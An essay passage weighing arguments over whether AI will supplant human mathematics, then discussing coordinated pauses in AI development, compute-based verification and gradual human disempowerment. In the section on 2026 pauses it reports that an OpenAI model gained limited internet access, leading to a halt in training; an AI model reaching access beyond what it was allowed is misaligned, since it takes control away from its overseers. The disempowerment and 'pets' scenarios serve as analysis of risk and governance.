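Alessandro Della Corte, a mathematician at the University of Camerino, doubts for historical reasons that AI could replace human mathematics. In *All the math we will not see* (2026), he imagines Babylon in 600 BC with today's AI technology but only Babylonian and Egyptian mathematics to train on. He thinks hardly anyone would expect that AI to work out how a paraboloid balances, as Archimedes did, or to solve the brachistochrone problem of finding the curve down which a bead slides between two points in the least time. He also thinks that if the machine were in London in 1550, it would not have come up with forcing, the technique Paul Cohen invented in 1963 to show that the usual axioms can't prove the continuum hypothesis. In his view, people are cautious in these cases because they know how far mathematics still had to go, but they drop this caution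 about today's AI because they can't see the mathematics still to come.

To explain the difference, he says that mathematics comes from existing mathematics, from stimuli in the outside world (such as map-making, gambling and heat engines) and from some internal labour that nobody understands well. A mathematician knows a tiny fraction of existing mathematics but constantly gets ideas from the world. AI models have a vast amount of existing mathematics to draw on but almost no stimuli from the outside world.

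The thought experiment is unfair as a prediction about AI because it compares one machine with 2,500 years of human effort. Babylonian scholars didn't invent forcing either, so a fairer comparison would give them and the machine the same number of years, and it isn't obvious which would do better. The machine might also fail simply because a few hundred clay tablets are far too little text to train a language model. The shortage of outside stimuli could be temporary, since the AIs in Borretti's chain use the new mathematics for science and engineering, where they would run into plenty of practical problems.

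The Babylonian example supports a stronger argument than the one Della Corte makes. The surviving tablets mostly show worked procedures, without proofs from axioms, so a Babylonian AI couldn't have trained on anything like Lean. Somebody first had to invent the standard of proof that Lean enforces. The objection about reinforcement learning also applies here, over centuries. A model that learns by satisfying a checker gets very good at mathematics as its makers already define it, but nothing in the training pushes it to change that definition.

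*Position: LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) states the claim about ability outright, using Einstein's general relativity as its example. It argues that language models could plausibly prove the theorems once they had the premises, but are "structurally incapable" of the leap that produces the premises. One clear counterexample would refute this, but the Unique Games code isn't one, because OpenAI's model invented it to prove a statement it had been given.

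Near the end of his essay, Della Corte raises a different concern, that even if AI does come up with worthwhile new paradigms, its mathematics "will be its own", and people may never see what they would have produced themselves. No improvement in AI could resolve this, and Borretti needn't dispute it, since he never said that AI would produce the same mathematics. Della Corte also has a more practical worry, that mathematics will become more uniform if everyone uses the same few tools. Dominique Manchon adds in a comment that the mathematics people and models learn from now includes all the AI slop produced so far. Lean can filter out only the false results, so the dull ones would remain.

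In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, the philosopher and mathematician Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2026) contrasts two models of progress. In the "checklist" model, mathematics advances by proving the statements that people have designated as major problems. In the "generative encounter" model, mathematics is open-ended, and its direction is negotiated with human purposes, desires and experience. She points out that people drew up the checklist rather recently. That's true of the famous ones, since Hilbert's list dates from 1900 and the Millennium problems from 2000, when mathematics was already thousands of years old. So an AI that finished the list would have completed only a small part of mathematics.

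Antieau (2026), in *Fast math/slow math*, goes further, saying that mathematics "cannot be solved any more than human experience can be", because it isn't just a collection of true statements. He may be right, but he also calls the fear among mathematicians "fundamentally economic" and warns that they can't expect to keep their place in society unless they use every tool to help with its problems. If mathematics depends on human purposes, AI can't complete it alone. But people who aren't mathematicians also have purposes, and they can tell an AI what they want. Borretti's forecast about who does the work could therefore come true under either of Kasirzadeh's models.

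### Whether people could stop it

Borretti's other, more hopeful qualification is that people can choose whether to make themselves obsolete. He reserves the word "inevitable" for things like the orbits of the planets. He calls AGI a "devil's bargain" that may bring life extension and other marvels sooner but takes away people's control over the future.

Earlier in the essay he argued that firms which keep people in the loop will lose to firms that don't. A firm that stops developing AI should lose in the same way. Imagine two laboratories that can each stop or continue, with these invented scores for the first of them:

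| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory stops** | 3 | 0 |
| **Laboratory continues** | 4 | 1 |

The laboratory gains a point by continuing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both continue and score 1 each, although they would each score 3 if both stopped. Borretti's two claims are therefore compatible only if "we can choose" means that everyone chooses together. A two-point penalty for continuing would make stopping the better choice for each laboratory, whatever the other does.

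If the bargain is as bad as he thinks, the winner ends up obsolete too, and the 4 should be lower, say 2. Each laboratory would then rather stop as long as the other does, so the obstacle is a lack of trust. That is easier to fix than greed, but the laboratories would first have to believe him about the danger.

An agreement to stop AI progress would have to specify what to stop. It would be hard to ban AI mathematics alone, because the models that prove theorems also write software. The parties would also need to detect cheating. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, but as training methods improve, developers need fewer chips to reach the same ability, so any limit would have to keep falling. Nearly everyone would also have to comply. If ten developers each had an independent 95% chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that all ten kept it would be about 60%.

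Researchers have halted their own work before. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and the pause held until scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the next year. But few laboratories could do the experiments, little money was at stake yet, and the biologists always meant to resume.

The steps taken in 2026 were smaller than those Borretti has in mind. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited access to the internet. These pauses show that a leading company can stop without collapsing, though OpenAI stopped to fix its safety measures and published its 722 mathematics papers five days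 after resuming. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should stay under human control. Neither account mentions a limit on how capable AI may become.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide useful time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. They note that some of the AI industry's fiercest critics share its belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, which is why those critics focus on slowing AI down. This describes Borretti fairly well. Kapoor and colleagues think the speed at which people and organisations change will matter more. An AI might design a drug in a week, but the trials would still take years. Such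 obstacles would give governments time to act, and they weaken the competition argument wherever a firm can't exploit a discovery immediately. They protect mathematicians less, because proofs don't have to go through clinical trials.

### Pets, at best

If people don't stop AI progress, Borretti expects them to become "at best, like pets under the care of vastly more powerful entities". "At best" implies that the owner is kind. Even a pet that lives very comfortably has an owner who decides where it lives, whether it breeds and sometimes when it dies, and it can do nothing if that owner loses interest.

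Borretti's list of copes doesn't support this conclusion. An AI could prove better theorems than any person without owning anything or giving anyone orders, just as mathematicians don't run the universities that employ them. He needs a further argument that ability would lead to power.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, each institution has less reason to care what people want. People's losses of influence also reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence the governments that might have protected those workers. This can happen without any AI rebelling or anyone intending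 it. Political scientists have noticed something similar in states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and so often have less reason to listen to them.

Borretti's reply to the sixth cope gives a small example of the same process. Mathematicians have had some say over science because scientists needed people who understood the mathematics. If AIs supplied the mathematics to other AIs, nobody would need to persuade mathematicians, and they would lose that say.

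One reply is that people keep influence in other ways. Pensioners produce little, yet they vote, own property and fare well in most democracies. People could likewise own the AI systems, tax them, and use them to spot and resist a loss of control. Kapoor and colleagues also regard existing institutions as a source of stability, provided that people reform them, though they weren't responding to Kulveit and his co-authors.

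Pensioners depend on laws that working people enforce and expect to benefit from later, so their position is less secure than it looks. Kulveit and his colleagues worry that votes and property rights would weaken once the state no longer needed the people who hold them. The reply is strongest if people secure these protections early, while governments and companies still need their work.
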